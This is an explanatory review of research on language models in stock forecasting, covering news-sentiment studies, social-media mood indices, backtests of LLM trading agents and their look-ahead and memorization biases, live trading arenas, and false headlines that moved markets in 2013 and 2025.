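Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT and DeepSeek*, gave GPT-3.5 the headlines and news alerts from the front page of the *Wall Street Journal* from 1996 to 2022 and asked whether each meant that the stock market would go up or down. They calculated the shares of good and bad news for each month and tested whether these predicted the return of the whole American market.

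When the share of good news was one standard deviation above average, the market's return above the risk-free rate was about 0.53 percentage points higher the following month. The forecast remained significant for up to six months. Bad news coincided with lower returns in the same month but did not predict later returns. Since prices kept rising after good news instead of falling back, Chen and colleagues conclude that investors absorb good news slowly, especially in downturns and uncertain times. The lack of a reversal also suggests that the signal measures information rather than mood.

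They also simulated an investor who divided money between shares and a risk-free asset each month from 2006 to 2022, according to the forecast. The investor's Sharpe ratio was 0.51, against 0.30 for the market. The forecast had reduced the squared error by only 1.17% compared with always predicting the average past return, but John Campbell and Samuel Thompson showed in 2008 why so little can be worth so much. The squared monthly Sharpe ratio rises by roughly the share of variation that the forecast explains:

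0.30² / 12 + 0.0117 = 0.0192 a month, or 0.23 a year

The square root of 0.23 is 0.48, close to the reported 0.51. But a Sharpe ratio measured over 17 years has a standard error of about 0.24, so even a gap of 0.21 is not firmly established.

This finding seems to conflict with Lopez-Lira and Tang's, in which most of the drift after headlines about single companies followed bad news. The difference may come from short selling, which is difficult and expensive in small companies, so bad news takes time to reach their prices. Investors can bet against the whole market cheaply through index futures.

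Chen and colleagues ran the same prompts on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Its ratings of good and bad news matched the market's moves in the same month but did not forecast later ones. The ratings were highly correlated with Baker and Wurgler's sentiment index, while ChatGPT's were not. Chen and colleagues infer that DeepSeek's ratings reflect investors' mood and ChatGPT's reflect news about the economy. However, a good measure of mood should also predict lower returns later, and DeepSeek's ratings did not.

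BERT and the Loughran-McDonald word list also failed to forecast the market, so the result depends on one family of models, which an investor in 2006 had no way of choosing. GPT-3.5 had also trained on text up to September 2021, which covers nearly the whole test period. Chen and colleagues argue that this does not matter, because the model's lead over BERT was steady, with no jump after BERT's release in 2018. But GPT-3.5 could have memorized events from 2006 as well as from 2020, and that would also produce a steady lead. The forecasts held up in their test on weeks after September 2021, which is better evidence, although that test covers little more than a year. DeepSeek had trained on later text and still did worse, which also counts against memorization as the explanation.

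### Posts that investors label themselves

Tweets about how people feel and photographs of uprisings are only loosely connected to shares. Posts on StockTwits, a social network for investors, are about particular stocks, and users can tag each post as bullish or bearish. These tags give researchers labels chosen by the people whose mood they want to measure.

Many posts have no tag, so a person or a model has to classify them. One common tool is FinBERT, which Dogu Araci released in 2019. (Other researchers have given the same name to similar models.) Araci trained BERT further on Reuters financial news, then on about 4,800 sentences that 16 people with finance or business backgrounds had marked as positive, negative or neutral for the share price. FinBERT gives a probability for each of these three labels, and researchers often subtract the negative probability from the positive one to get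 a score. But the training labels record the tone of a news sentence, meaning what it implies for a company. A post such as "lost my rent on this, buying more" sounds gloomy, but its author is bullish. LLMs have trained on far more slang and sarcasm and can follow an instruction to judge the author's view.

ChatGPT did badly in an early test of predicting stock prices with the help of social media posts. In *The Wall Street Neophyte*, Xie, Han and colleagues (2023) gave it ten days of prices and tweets for a stock and asked whether the price would rise or fall on the next trading day. They used three datasets of heavily traded American stocks. The table gives the share of correct answers.

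| Method | 2019–2020 | 2014–2015 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, prices only | 53.1% | 52.2% | 52.5% |
| ChatGPT, one-word answer | 53.1% | 50.4% | 55.4% |
| ChatGPT, answer and explanation | 48.4% | 51.3% | 48.3% |
| SLOT, a network trained for the task | 54.8% | 58.7% | 55.9% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT did worse than even simple regression. This was true on all three datasets when ChatGPT explained its answer. As in Lopez-Lira and Tang's test, the explanation came after the answer and so could not improve it. When ChatGPT answered in one word, it matched regression on one dataset, did worse on another and did better on the third. Removing the tweets made the one-word answers worse on two datasets and better on the third. The model dates from early 2023, so these results are little guide to what current models can do.

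More recent work combines posts into a measure of mood for the whole market. Gu, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2025), in *GIFfluence*, used the short looping animations, called GIFs, that people add to StockTwits posts. They scored each GIF by how its users had tagged their posts:

score = (bullish posts − bearish posts) / all posts with that GIF

If a GIF of a rocket flying to the moon has appeared in 1,000 posts, 400 tagged bullish, 50 tagged bearish and the rest untagged, its score is (400 − 50) / 1,000 = 0.35. Each day's score uses only posts up to that day, to avoid look-ahead bias. The daily index is the average score of the GIFs posted that day, weighted by how often each appeared. The method uses no neural network, so a reader can trace the index back to its posts.

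From September 2020 to October 2024, when the index was one standard deviation higher, the S&P 500's return was 27.3 basis points higher that day and 126.5 lower over the following month. The pattern was stronger for small and volatile stocks. Extreme readings in either direction went with heavier trading and preceded a more volatile week. High readings preceded flows into share funds and out of bond funds. The index was lower on cloudy days and when governments tightened COVID lockdowns, but it was unrelated to whether companies beat analysts' earnings forecasts that day. These results match the mood theory more completely than those of the other studies here.

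The later fall is more than four times the initial rise, so it reversed more than one day's excitement. Gu and colleagues suggest that a high reading partly reflects optimism that had already built up. The sample contains only about 50 separate months, including the boom in small speculative shares in early 2021 and the slump of 2022, so one cycle may account for much of the result.

A longer sample shows the same pattern with smaller effects. In *Market Signals from Social Media*, Cookson, Lu and colleagues (2025) combined posts from StockTwits, Twitter and the investment site Seeking Alpha for 2013 to 2021, after removing the part that company news could explain. High sentiment followed about five days of rising prices, and those gains reversed over the next 20 days. In a January 2025 draft, they estimated the fall in the S&P 500 at 37 basis points for each standard deviation of sentiment.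 Attention, measured by the number of posts, instead rose after heavy trading and falling prices, and prices then kept falling.

A strategy that moved money in and out of the market based on both measures earned about 4.6% a year above the risk-free rate, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.2. That ratio is high by historical standards, but American shares did unusually well in those years, with a ratio close to 1. Since sentiment follows recent returns, past prices may provide part of the same signal. But Cookson and colleagues found that switching between momentum and other common factors could not reproduce the returns.

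Lachana and Schröder similarly found that sentiment in Seeking Alpha's market column, measured with the Loughran-McDonald word list, was related to short-term market returns but caused no permanent change in prices.

### Bots, self-selected users and deleted posts

Bots write some of the posts. Cookson and colleagues drop any user who posted more than 1,000 times in a day. This removes the crudest bots, but a hundred accounts that each post 50 times a day would get through. Anyone who knows that funds analyse these posts has a motive to plant misleading ones, a problem that "False headlines and filings written for machine readers" discusses.

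The human users choose to be on social media, and they differ from investors in general. Bollen and colleagues acknowledged that Twitter's users in 2008 were mostly English speakers in the United States. Lachanski and Pav read 3,000 of the tweets and found nothing connected with the value of any share. Investor platforms attract more relevant users, but mostly amateurs. Cookson and colleagues' attention index followed other measures of small investors' attention about twice as closely as it followed measures of professionals' attention. A single common factor explains 47% of the variation in sentiment across the three platforms, compared with 33% if they were completely unrelated. That corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.2 between platforms, so the choice of platform can change the signal.

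Deleted posts cause a subtler error. Lachanski and Pav thought it very unlikely that the missing 10% of tweets had contained the original effect. The danger is greater for a trading backtest, because people may delete predictions that turned out wrong. The archived predictions would then look more accurate than the full set was. This is a form of look-ahead bias, and the only sure way to avoid it is to collect posts as they appear.

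### GameStop

In January 2021, members of the Reddit forum WallStreetBets urged one another to buy shares in GameStop, a struggling chain of video-game shops. Hedge funds had bet heavily against the company, and the number of shares sold short exceeded the number available for public trading. A rising price would force some of these funds to buy shares to limit their losses, which would push the price up further. GameStop closed at about $17 on 4 January and at about $348 on 27 January. It had fallen to about $41 by 19 February.

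The rise and fall look like the result of investor mood, and the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission largely agreed in a report that October. They found that short sellers' purchases made up only a small part of the buying, and that positive sentiment had kept the price up for weeks. The number of accounts trading the share each day had grown from under 10,000 at the start of the month to almost 900,000.

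Sentiment models generally treat each post as a separate reading of investors' mood. But on WallStreetBets, members replied to one another, posted pictures of their positions and encouraged each other not to sell. Thousands of bullish posts could come from a few widely copied ones, so counting them overstated how many people had reached that view independently. The label "bullish" also could not distinguish members who thought the company was undervalued from those who wanted to hurt the hedge funds or were joining in for fun.

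The episode also shows how dangerous it is to trade on a reversal. An investor who judged on Friday 22 January that the mood had gone too far could have sold GameStop short at $65. By the following Wednesday the position had lost about $283 a share, more than four times the amount sold. Few lenders would have let the investor keep it open, even though the price was well below $65 four weeks after the sale. Mood alone did not determine when the price fell. On 28 January it dropped 44% after Robinhood and other brokers stopped customers from buying the shares, because the clearing house that settles trades had demanded far more collateral from the brokers.

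## A test of AI trading agents that keeps out tomorrow's news

The systems described so far turn a text into a score, and a fixed rule turns the score into a trade. An LLM trading agent does both. At each decision, the program puts prices, news and its current holdings into a prompt, asks a language model what to buy and sell, and passes the orders to a broker or simulator. Many published agents beat the market in backtests. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, put six models through a stricter backtest that kept out later information, and found no sign that any of them could pick stocks. Other researchers who took the same precaution have reported large paper profits from language models. Much of the disagreement seems to come from which stocks they traded and how soon after the news.

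### Four ways a backtest flatters an agent

Many datasets give each headline a calendar date, and a backtest then matches it with that day's closing price. Suppose the pump maker's shares close at €50, the company lowers its forecast five minutes later, and the shares open at €48.20 the next morning. A backtest that matches by date sells at €50, using news published after the close, and records a gain of €1.80 a share.

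Wang measured the effect with a rule that uses no AI. It buys a stock for one day after a headline about earnings above estimates or a raised outlook, and sells short after a miss or a cut. On 2026 data, the rule earned 32.0 bp per trade when headlines were matched by date and trades ran from close to close. It lost 6.7 bp per trade when the same headlines were matched by publication time and trades started at the next opening. The difference comes from the 178 headlines published after the close, which earned 103.0 bp per trade under the first method and lost 8.3 bp under the second. If each of those headlines led to one trade, the other trades lost about 16 bp each even under the first method, so the whole profit came from trading on news before it was published.

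The model's memory of the test period is a second problem, as it was in the earlier backtests with Llama 2 and GPT-4, and correct timestamps don't fix it.

Market exposure can also look like skill, and the list of shares the agent may trade can add to the effect. Wang's benchmark uses 56 of today's largest American companies. Equal investments in all 56 would have returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Nobody at the start of 2020 knew which companies would still be among the largest in 2026.

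The last problem is luck. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can trade differently each time it is tested on the same days. Two runs of the same model over the same period, differing only in random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. Reruns with the same seed after small code changes differed from the originals by 5.4 points, so the variation probably comes mostly from the models' randomness.

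### How rta-bench-1 works

Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, replays three stretches of the American stock market: the rise of 2026 up to 11 November, the long fall of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. The agent makes trading decisions after every fifth market close. Its prompt describes the market and the agent's portfolio, and lists each stock with its recent returns, technical indicators and up to three headlines from the past 72 hours. A headline appears only if it was published before the close. The agent starts with $100,000, can hold at most ten stocks and cannot sell short. Its orders execute at the next day's opening price and cost at least 5 basis points each.

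Each period comes in two versions. Named runs show the real tickers and dates. Blind runs replace tickers with codes such as S01 and dates with day numbers, and rescale prices to start at 100, which makes it harder for a model to recognise what it is trading.

Software can still leak future information by accident, so there is also a check for such leaks. It takes a recorded run and replaces every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones. If anything in the agent's earlier prompts changes, later information must have reached those prompts. Wang tested the check by planting 48 leaks in recorded runs. It missed 12 at first, all in 2026, because those leaks lasted only one evening and none of the chosen days in that period was a day when the agent made a decision. After the check was moved to decision days, it caught all 48.

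Wang then looked for skill in two ways. The first is a regression that splits an agent's daily return above that of Treasury bills into factor exposures and alpha:

excess return = alpha + b1 × market + b2 × size + b3 × growth + b4 × momentum + noise

The market factor is SPY's return above Treasury bills. The agent's exposure to it, b1, is the "beta" in the paper's title. The other factors are the extra returns of small companies, growth companies and stocks that had risen over the preceding months.

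The second method compares the agent's stock picks with random ones. For every purchase or sale, Wang swapped the stock for a random one from the same sector on the same day, 1,000 times. On average, a run without skill should rank at the 50th percentile among these random versions.

### What 91 runs earned

The six models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, three of Anthropic's Claude models and Meta's very small Llama 3.2 3B. Together they completed 91 runs. The table shows average total returns in the blind runs, with three benchmarks below.

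| Trader | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
| All 56 stocks, equal amounts | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |
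| SPY | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |

Every model trailed the index in 2026 and lost less than the index in 2022, largely because the agents kept around half of their money in cash. They also moved money in and out of shares at bad times. They had 69% of their money in shares when the market peaked in February 2020, but had cut this to 14% by the low of 23 March. By the end of June, when most of the rebound was over, they had raised it to only 42%. A simple trend-following rule beat every model in 2026 and 2020 but did worse than five of the six in 2022.

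No run had a statistically significant alpha, but this is weak evidence that the agents lacked skill, because one year of returns is very noisy. An agent with a true alpha of 5% a year would pass the usual significance threshold only about one time in ten. The average alpha over all runs is stronger evidence. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% range from −4.7% to 0.1%, so the agents are unlikely to have had much skill on average. In the median run, the four exposures made up 78% of the return, measured by the absolute size of each part.

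The agents' 9,101 individual trades support the same conclusion. On average, runs ranked at the 54th percentile against random stocks from the same sector. Seven of the 91 runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, compared with the four or five expected in each group by chance. The stocks the agents sold beat the index by 0.32% over the next five days.

Instructions in the prompt changed how much the agents invested but did not improve their choice of stocks. A single rule to hold 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain or worse cut the share of GPT-5.6 Luna's portfolio held in stocks by 30.3 percentage points and the portfolio's largest fall from a peak by 9.4 points. Wang concludes that such agents are useful for carrying out a strategy, but that the builder has to supply the trading advantage.

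### Trading without the headlines

All five models that traded more than a few times tended to choose stocks with good news. This earned them nothing, because the benchmark's news score, which comes from a finance word list, had a rank correlation of 0.004 with the stocks' returns relative to SPY over the next five days.

Wang reran GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash without any headlines, and again with each company's headlines replaced by another's. Without headlines, the return changed by −0.3 points on average (95% range −3.4 to +2.7). With the wrong company's headlines, it changed by −2.2 points (−5.3 to +1.1). These ranges are wide enough that headlines could still add two or three points, but there is no sign of a large benefit. In the normal runs, the agents gave news as the reason for 29% of their trades. Their worst five-day loss was 0.8 points larger without headlines. This was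 the only one of seven risk measures to change clearly, and the change could be due to chance.

The speed at which prices react to news probably explains much of this. For ten large stocks in 2026, Wang traced prices hour by hour after news about earnings or the company's outlook. By the next day's close, the shares had moved 0.92% in the direction of the news, including 0.40 percentage points in about the first hour. Trading after that hour would have gained an average of 0.41% after costs, but the sample has only 143 events and the gain is not statistically distinguishable from zero. For all 56 stocks, trading at the next opening after news published outside market hours also gained 0.41%, which was not statistically significant either. Wang's data neither establish nor rule out a drift in large stocks.

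### What the models remembered

Wang also tested the models' memory by giving them a company's name and a 20-day window in 2022, with no data, and asking how the share price had moved. GPT-5.6 Luna's guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, compared with 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.06 for Llama 3.2 3B. Luna got the direction right 75% of the time, against 53% for always giving the more common answer. For windows after Luna's training cutoff, its correlation was 0.25, with an uncertainty range that includes zero.

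Yet GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts from price data were no better when Wang added the company names. Across all the models, named runs earned only 1.3 points more than blind ones, and the named run had more market exposure in 38 of 43 pairs. A model can evidently store an answer without using it in a particular task, although another prompt might lead the model to use it.

The benchmark covers only very large companies, and its agents decide once a week, with one prompt and no tools for finding information. None of the six models was among the strongest available in November 2026. Each Claude model had only one seed per period, too few to rank it by Wang's own measure. The results don't show how agents would perform on small companies or when built around private data.

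### Two studies that found profits

*DATEDGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) keeps later events out of a model's memory by limiting its training data. It describes twelve language models trained from scratch, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024, each on about 100 billion tokens of web text collected up to its cutoff. The models are tiny by current standards, with 1.3 billion parameters.

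Teaching the models to follow instructions created another risk, because example answers written by a modern system could include information from later years. Yan and colleagues therefore had a modern system write questions and answers from each year's documents, using only the words in the document plus connecting words such as conjunctions and pronouns. A script rejected any answer that broke this rule. As a check, they measured how well a model predicted the text of company headlines from different dates. The 2020 model's predictions got steadily worse for headlines after 2020, as expected of a model without later knowledge.

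Each model then rated the following year's headlines as good, bad or neutral for the company, 61,290 headlines in all. A daily portfolio that bought shares of companies with good headlines and sold short those with bad ones had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20. When the 2024 model rated the headlines of every year, the ratio rose to 3.65. The difference between the two ratings also predicted returns, by 26.4 basis points per standard deviation. Knowledge of the future therefore improved performance, but most of the performance remained without it.

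The choice of model mattered far more. Before the instruction training, the same DatedGPT models had a Sharpe ratio of only 0.78. Other families of models with dated training text, tested in the same way, had ratios from 0.18 to 3.37, and an investor in 2014 could not have known which to pick.

In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) ran their test in real time, so the outcomes could not be in the model's training data. Every trading night from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked a leading American chatbot, with web search switched on, to score each company in the Russell 1000 index from −5 to +5. The chatbot chose what to read. A portfolio of the 20 highest-scored companies, bought at each market opening and replaced at the next, gained about 50% over the period, compared with 26% for the index. The lowest-scored companies did not do reliably worse than the market, so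 the scores did not help with short selling.

The paper gives this portfolio an alpha of 18.4 bp a day and a Sharpe ratio of 2.43 in the text, but 33.4 bp and 3.23 in the tables. Chen and Pu call the draft preliminary and keep updating the data, so the two sets of figures may come from different dates.

### Company size, timing and costs

| Test | Companies | Decisions | Costs deducted | Result |
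|---|---|---|---|---|
| rta-bench-1 | 56 very large | Weekly | At least 5 bp a trade | Average alpha −2.3% a year |
| GPT-4 rates headlines | All sizes | Daily | 10 bp a round trip | Sharpe ratio 1.29 |
| GPT-4 rates headlines | Largest third | Daily | None | Sharpe ratio 0.06 |
| DatedGPT rates headlines | Not stated | Daily | None | Sharpe ratio 3.20 |
| Chatbot searches the web | About 1,000 large | Daily | None | Sharpe ratio 2.43 or 3.23 |

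Company size explains a good part of the conflict. Lopez-Lira and Tang found their short-lived drift in small companies and almost none in the largest third, so a test on 56 very large companies should find little or no drift. The holding period also helps explain it, because the drift ended within two days, while Wang's agents decided once a week from headlines up to three days old.

The DatedGPT portfolio earned about 73 bp a day, more than twice as much as Lopez-Lira and Tang's. If it traded as heavily as theirs, a cost of 10 bp per round trip would take 19 bp a day and still leave 54. But the sample averages only about 22 headlines a day, so each day's portfolio held few stocks in equal amounts, and some of those stocks may have been too small to trade at the quoted price.

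Yan and colleagues also don't state how they handled headlines published after the close. Three of them wrote *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025), which counts such headlines as the next day's news. If they did the same for DatedGPT, its results don't have the error in Wang's example.

Chen and Pu's result is harder to reconcile with Wang's because it comes from large companies whose shares are easy to trade. The portfolio replaced about 57% of its stocks each day, so even a round-trip cost of 10 bp would reduce returns by less than 6 bp a day. Their chatbot could search the web and choose among a thousand companies every day, and it may have been better at picking stocks.

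There are reasons to be cautious about these results. A Sharpe ratio measured over 158 trading days has a standard error of about 1.3, and the market rose strongly during this period. The chatbot's top picks, including Broadcom and Nvidia, were among the winners of the AI boom. The regression also gives the portfolio a market exposure of only about 0.3, which is implausibly low for such stocks. Chen and Pu measured returns from opening to opening, whereas the standard daily factors run from close to close, so the two overlap only during trading hours. If they used the standard factors, the mismatch would make the exposure look too low and count ordinary market gains as alpha. With a true exposure of 1.2, that could account for around half of the 18.4 bp, but it cannot account for all of the 24-point lead over the index.

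### Testing a forecast for memory

Gao and colleagues developed a test for researchers who cannot train their own models. They gave Llama 3.3, whose training text ends in December 2023, a company's name, its ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price went up or down that day. The model had to answer "up", "down" or "unknown". They then added the probabilities of "up" and "down". A sum near 1 means that the model remembers, or seems to remember, the day.

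On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only the company's name and the date 29 July, the model assigned a 99.99% probability to "up". Any backtest in which the model rates the Kodak headline may therefore be measuring its recall of the price rise.

The recall measure averaged about 0.88 for 2020, a year of heavy market coverage, and was below 0.0001 for every headline from 2024. Gao and colleagues then tested whether the model's ratings of 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023 worked better where recall was high:

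next-day return = (0.141% + 0.162% × recall) × rating + other terms

The rating is +1 (good), 0 (neutral) or −1. Where the model recalled nothing, a good rating went with a return 0.14 percentage points higher than a neutral one. Where it was certain, the difference was 0.30 points.

Memory is the likely reason, though perhaps not the only one. Dramatic price moves attract coverage, so the model remembers them best, but any sensible rating would also appear more powerful on days when prices move a lot. Gao and colleagues argue that their reading is supported by the effect's disappearance in 2024. But recall was practically zero for all the 2024 headlines, so the regression had almost no differences in recall to compare.

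In 2024, when the model could not have seen the outcomes, each step up in the rating still predicted a next-day return 0.44 percentage points higher, so although memory inflates these backtests, it does not create the whole signal.

### Subtracting what a model remembers

Training dated models is expensive, and they stay small. Two newer methods leave the large model unchanged and correct its answers as it writes them. Both adjust the raw scores that the model gives every candidate before choosing each piece of text.

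Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, use two small helper models. One has trained on the later information that the large model should ignore and the other on text to be kept. The difference between them shows which words later knowledge favours:

adjusted score = large model's score + α × (score without later text − score with later text)

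Here α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a large model scores "up" at 2.0 and "down" at 1.0 for a company's next year. The helper with later text scores them 1.5 and 0.2, and the other helper scores both 0.6. With α at 1, "up" falls to 2.0 + (0.6 − 1.5) = 1.1 and "down" rises to 1.0 + (0.6 − 0.2) = 1.4, so the answer changes from "up" to "down".

In Merchant and Levy's tests, the method greatly reduced a model's recall of past company takeovers with little loss of general ability. Even helpers that only count three-word sequences worked well on a standard test of forgetting. The method is sensitive to format. If the helpers predict a ticker where the large model is about to write a company name, the difference between the helpers' predictions is noise. Merchant and Levy did not run a trading backtest.

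FinCAD, a method that Li, Wang and Ma (2026) present in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, needs no helpers. It runs the same model twice, once with the full financial data and once with only the company, the date and an instruction designed to bring out its memories:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

The strength α varies by company and date. It rises when the model is more confident about the company on that date than it usually is, which suggests a specific memory rather than a general belief that, say, Nvidia is a strong company. Otherwise, α is zero and nothing changes.

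Li, Wang and Ma tested five models on five very large companies. For the model most affected, the correction lowered backtest returns for 2010 to 2020 by an average of 67.1%. Results for 2025 hardly changed for the three larger models, which suggests that the method mostly removed the effect of memory. Li, Wang and Ma also ranked eleven models by their backtests and by their 2025 results. The correction raised the correlation between the two rankings from 0.78 to 0.85, a small change for eleven models. Both methods need a model's raw scores at every step, which are available from models with downloadable weights but generally not from commercial chatbots.

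### Agents at live prices

A live test cannot give models information from the future. Public arenas such as LiveTradeBench, AI-Trader and Agent Market Arena let models trade as prices and news arrive. But once the trading days have passed, nobody can rerun LiveTradeBench's 50-day test for a model released later, or repeat it to see how much of the result was luck.

Alpha Arena drew the most attention. In October and November 2025, the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency futures for about two weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%. The other four, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost between about 30% and just over 60%. Because the models traded with borrowed money and each ran only once over a short period, the ranking is weak evidence of which model is the better trader.

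*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), by Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, covers a far larger record from two systems that their own laboratory built. In one, 3,505 users funded accounts with real money, and a Qwen model traded twelve joke cryptocurrencies for each of them over 21 days, at a fee of 2.3% per trade. The median account lost about half its value, and 16.2% of accounts finished in profit. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 accounts bought the same coin within one hour.

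The second system ran more than 500 agents on cryptocurrency futures from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated money at live prices. Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of human traders on the same exchange. The human sample came from a leaderboard, which may favour better traders. By late July the agents had lost $217,000 in total, and they would have lost $148,000 even without fees. The simulation assumed that every order went through at the displayed price, so real trading would probably have cost more.

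As in Wang's runs, the setup shaped the agents' behaviour more than their judgement did. The agents borrowed according to a risk slider set by users, and their median leverage was five times in both calm and volatile markets. The prompt listed the day's three biggest gainers, and agents bought the third 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not listed. Barton and colleagues also replayed 416 recorded situations with several leading models and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. This is some evidence that stronger models would not have helped Wang's agents, although it comes from a different market and a short horizon.

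A profitable record can also have little to do with the language model. Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside the Trading Loop* that their system's simulated brokerage account gained 34.5% between 11 March and 28 August 2026, against 14.4% for SPY, but had a larger maximum drawdown than SPY. Over that period the account ran on fixed fallback rules instead of the language model's judgements, and its portfolio favoured stocks that had been rising. The only tests of versions that used the model were later replays of the same period.

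Public funds have longer records but disclose little about how they use AI. The AI Powered Equity ETF, an American fund with a stock-picking system built on IBM's Watson, began in 2017, before modern language models existed. It trailed the S&P 500 by a wide margin over its first six years. ESMA's comparison is more recent and found that European funds that say they use AI had no significant advantage in alpha, but it cannot separate funds whose models choose the trades from those whose analysts use a chatbot to summarise reports.

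## False headlines and filings written for machine readers

The backtests described so far assume that the news is genuine and that nobody wrote it with a trading model in mind. But false news reports have moved the whole American stock market within minutes, and companies appear to have changed the wording of their filings since investors began processing them by computer. The press tends to blame trading programs for these market moves, but there is little evidence for this.

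### The false report of explosions at the White House

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, after phishing attempts on its corporate network, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). The hackers falsely posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. In the table, the movements of the Dow Jones index come from *Tweeting Triggers Turmoil* (2013), and the time of the correction comes from the Associated Press (2013).

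| New York time | Event | Dow Jones index |
|---|---|---|
| 1:07 p.m. | The index starts to fall on the false tweet | 14,698 |
| 1:10 p.m. | The index reaches its low | 14,556 |
| 1:12 p.m. | AP announces that the report is false | |
| 1:17 p.m. | The index has regained the whole loss | about 14,698 |

The fall was 142 points, or just under 1%. Oil fell too, while gold and the dollar rose. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014) puts the loss in stock value at $130 billion. Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks* reported that investors sold $134 billion of shares, but that figure is almost certainly the fall in the shares' value, since it is about 1% of what the companies in the S&P 500 were then worth. Only people who traded in those ten minutes lost anything. A fund that sold $10 million of shares at the low and bought them back at 1:17 would have lost about $98,000.

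### Did programs read the tweet?

Dawn reported that most of the sellers were computers. It quoted Joe Saluzzi, co-founder of the brokerage Themis Trading and an outspoken critic of high-speed trading, who argued that people would not have reacted like that. Sean Murphy, who traded government bonds at Société Générale, also credited automatic trading with the recovery, according to IBTimes. Neither offered data on who had traded. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* attributes the same explanation to "several observers".

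Some details suggest that programs reading the tweet may not have started the selling. In Shine's *Computers on autopilot trading rattle Dow Jones*, a man who sold news feeds to trading firms said his service left out Twitter because it had too much noise and too little context. Bloomberg had added certain Twitter feeds to its terminals only the month before, according to BuzzFeed News' *The AP's Hacked Obama Tweet Moved The Market Over 100 Points*, and people read those terminals too. A person can see a headline and sell within three minutes. Many programs also sell whenever a price falls to a set level, without processing any text, so a few early sales by people or text-reading programs could have set off the rest.

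The evidence for 2020 is better. Scharnowski (2026), in *Social media, high-frequency trading, and market making after-hours*, studied President Trump's tweets from January to early November of that year. Twitter timestamps tweets to the millisecond, which made it possible to compare them with trades and price quotes for the index fund SPY at tenth-of-a-second intervals. Volatility rose less than a second after a tweet and returned to its earlier level after about ten seconds. Nobody can read a tweet and change an order that fast, so Scharnowski concludes that algorithms monitor social media around the clock.

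On average, however, the tweets had no effect on the direction of prices beyond the first two seconds. Much of the reaction came from the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, which widened the gap between their buying and selling prices and offered to trade fewer shares. The effect was stronger outside regular hours, when these firms have no duty to quote prices. So by 2020 programs reacted to posts within a second, but mainly by limiting risk rather than by selling for three minutes on a false report.

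### A tariff pause that nobody had announced

In April 2025, American shares fell for several days after Trump announced tariffs on goods from most countries. On Monday 7 April, a false report that he might suspend them for 90 days set off a rally. The timing comes from Czopek (2025), *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied*, and Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*.

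| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:30 a.m. | Fox News asks Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, about a 90-day pause. He answers that the president will decide. |
| 10:09 | Share prices start to climb. |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an X account with about 700 followers, posts that Hassett said Trump was considering a pause for all countries except China. |
| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an X account with 850,000 followers and no link to Bloomberg News, posts the same headline. |
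| 10:14 | ForexLive, a market news site, warns that the source is unclear. |
| About 10:15 | An anchor on the business channel CNBC reads the claim on air. |
| 10:18 | CNBC shows it in a banner. |
| 10:20 | Reuters distributes it, citing CNBC. |
| 10:33 | CNBC reports that the White House calls it "fake news". |

Share values swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, according to NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market swings* (2025). That is roughly 6% of the S&P 500's value, about six times the 2013 move in percentage terms. Axios' *Two days of historic volatility roil the markets* (2025) reports a rise of 8.3% in 34 minutes, which probably includes part of a rebound that began before the rumour. Shares lost the gain almost as quickly as they had made it.

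People made the decisions that spread the story. The owner of the Walter Bloomberg account told *The Wall Street Journal* that the headline seemed credible "given the market movement". Hammer Capital later wrote that it had only repeated what trading desks were sending around from 10:09. The rise in prices thus made the report seem true, and the report then pushed prices higher. At CNBC, an employee put the claim in the banner, mistakenly believing that colleagues had confirmed it.

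Nobody has published figures that separate human trades from automated ones that morning. Prices began to move two minutes before the first known post, so programs that monitored only X can't have started the rally, although they may have joined it. Nobody has identified the original headline. Axios links that week's wild swings to hedge funds that use quantitative strategies and borrowed money, but this isn't evidence about those ten minutes in particular.

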